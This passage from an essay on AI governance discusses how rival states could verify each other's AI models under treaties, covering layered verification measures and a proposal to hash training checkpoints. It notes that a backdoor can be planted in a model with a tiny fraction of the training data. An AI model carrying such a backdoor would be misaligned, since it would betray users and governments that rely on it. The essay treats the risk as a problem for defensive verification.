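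The main drawback would be that the model would probably be weaker than the ones each side already had, because neither side would want to contribute its best data or reveal its best training methods. That would make it a poor choice for designing weapons or finding software vulnerabilities. But Wiblin's example was a model that helps countries coordinate, and a weaker model that both sides trust may be more useful for that than a stronger one that only one side trusts. The weaker model could also serve as the trusted judge in Shulman's proposal for questioning a rival's stronger model.

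### Verification in treaties

Most research on how states could verify each other's AI is about treaties that would limit what each side may train or run. Cankaya and colleagues take their goals from one of the main proposals, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). That proposal combines six layers so that anyone cheating would have to get past all of them: security features on chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can later make possible agreements that states couldn't otherwise reach.

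A treaty of this kind can tolerate some cheating, such as a state secretly using 0.1% more computing than it declared. Cankaya aims for any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. But an attacker may need far less than 0.1% of a training set to plant a backdoor, so even a system that could enforce a limit on training might be unable to show that a particular model is safe to rely on.

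Some treaty rules would still help. One that Cankaya suggests would require developers to hash every checkpoint and the data used between checkpoints, and to give the hashes to an independent body. If another government later wanted to rely on the model, it could check the developer's account of the training against those hashes.

Governments have only begun to discuss such rules. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. There is no treaty yet for inspectors to verify. Meanwhile, developers in both countries are training models that the other country may one day want to check. If they don't record hashes now, any they produce later will be much weaker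 evidence.
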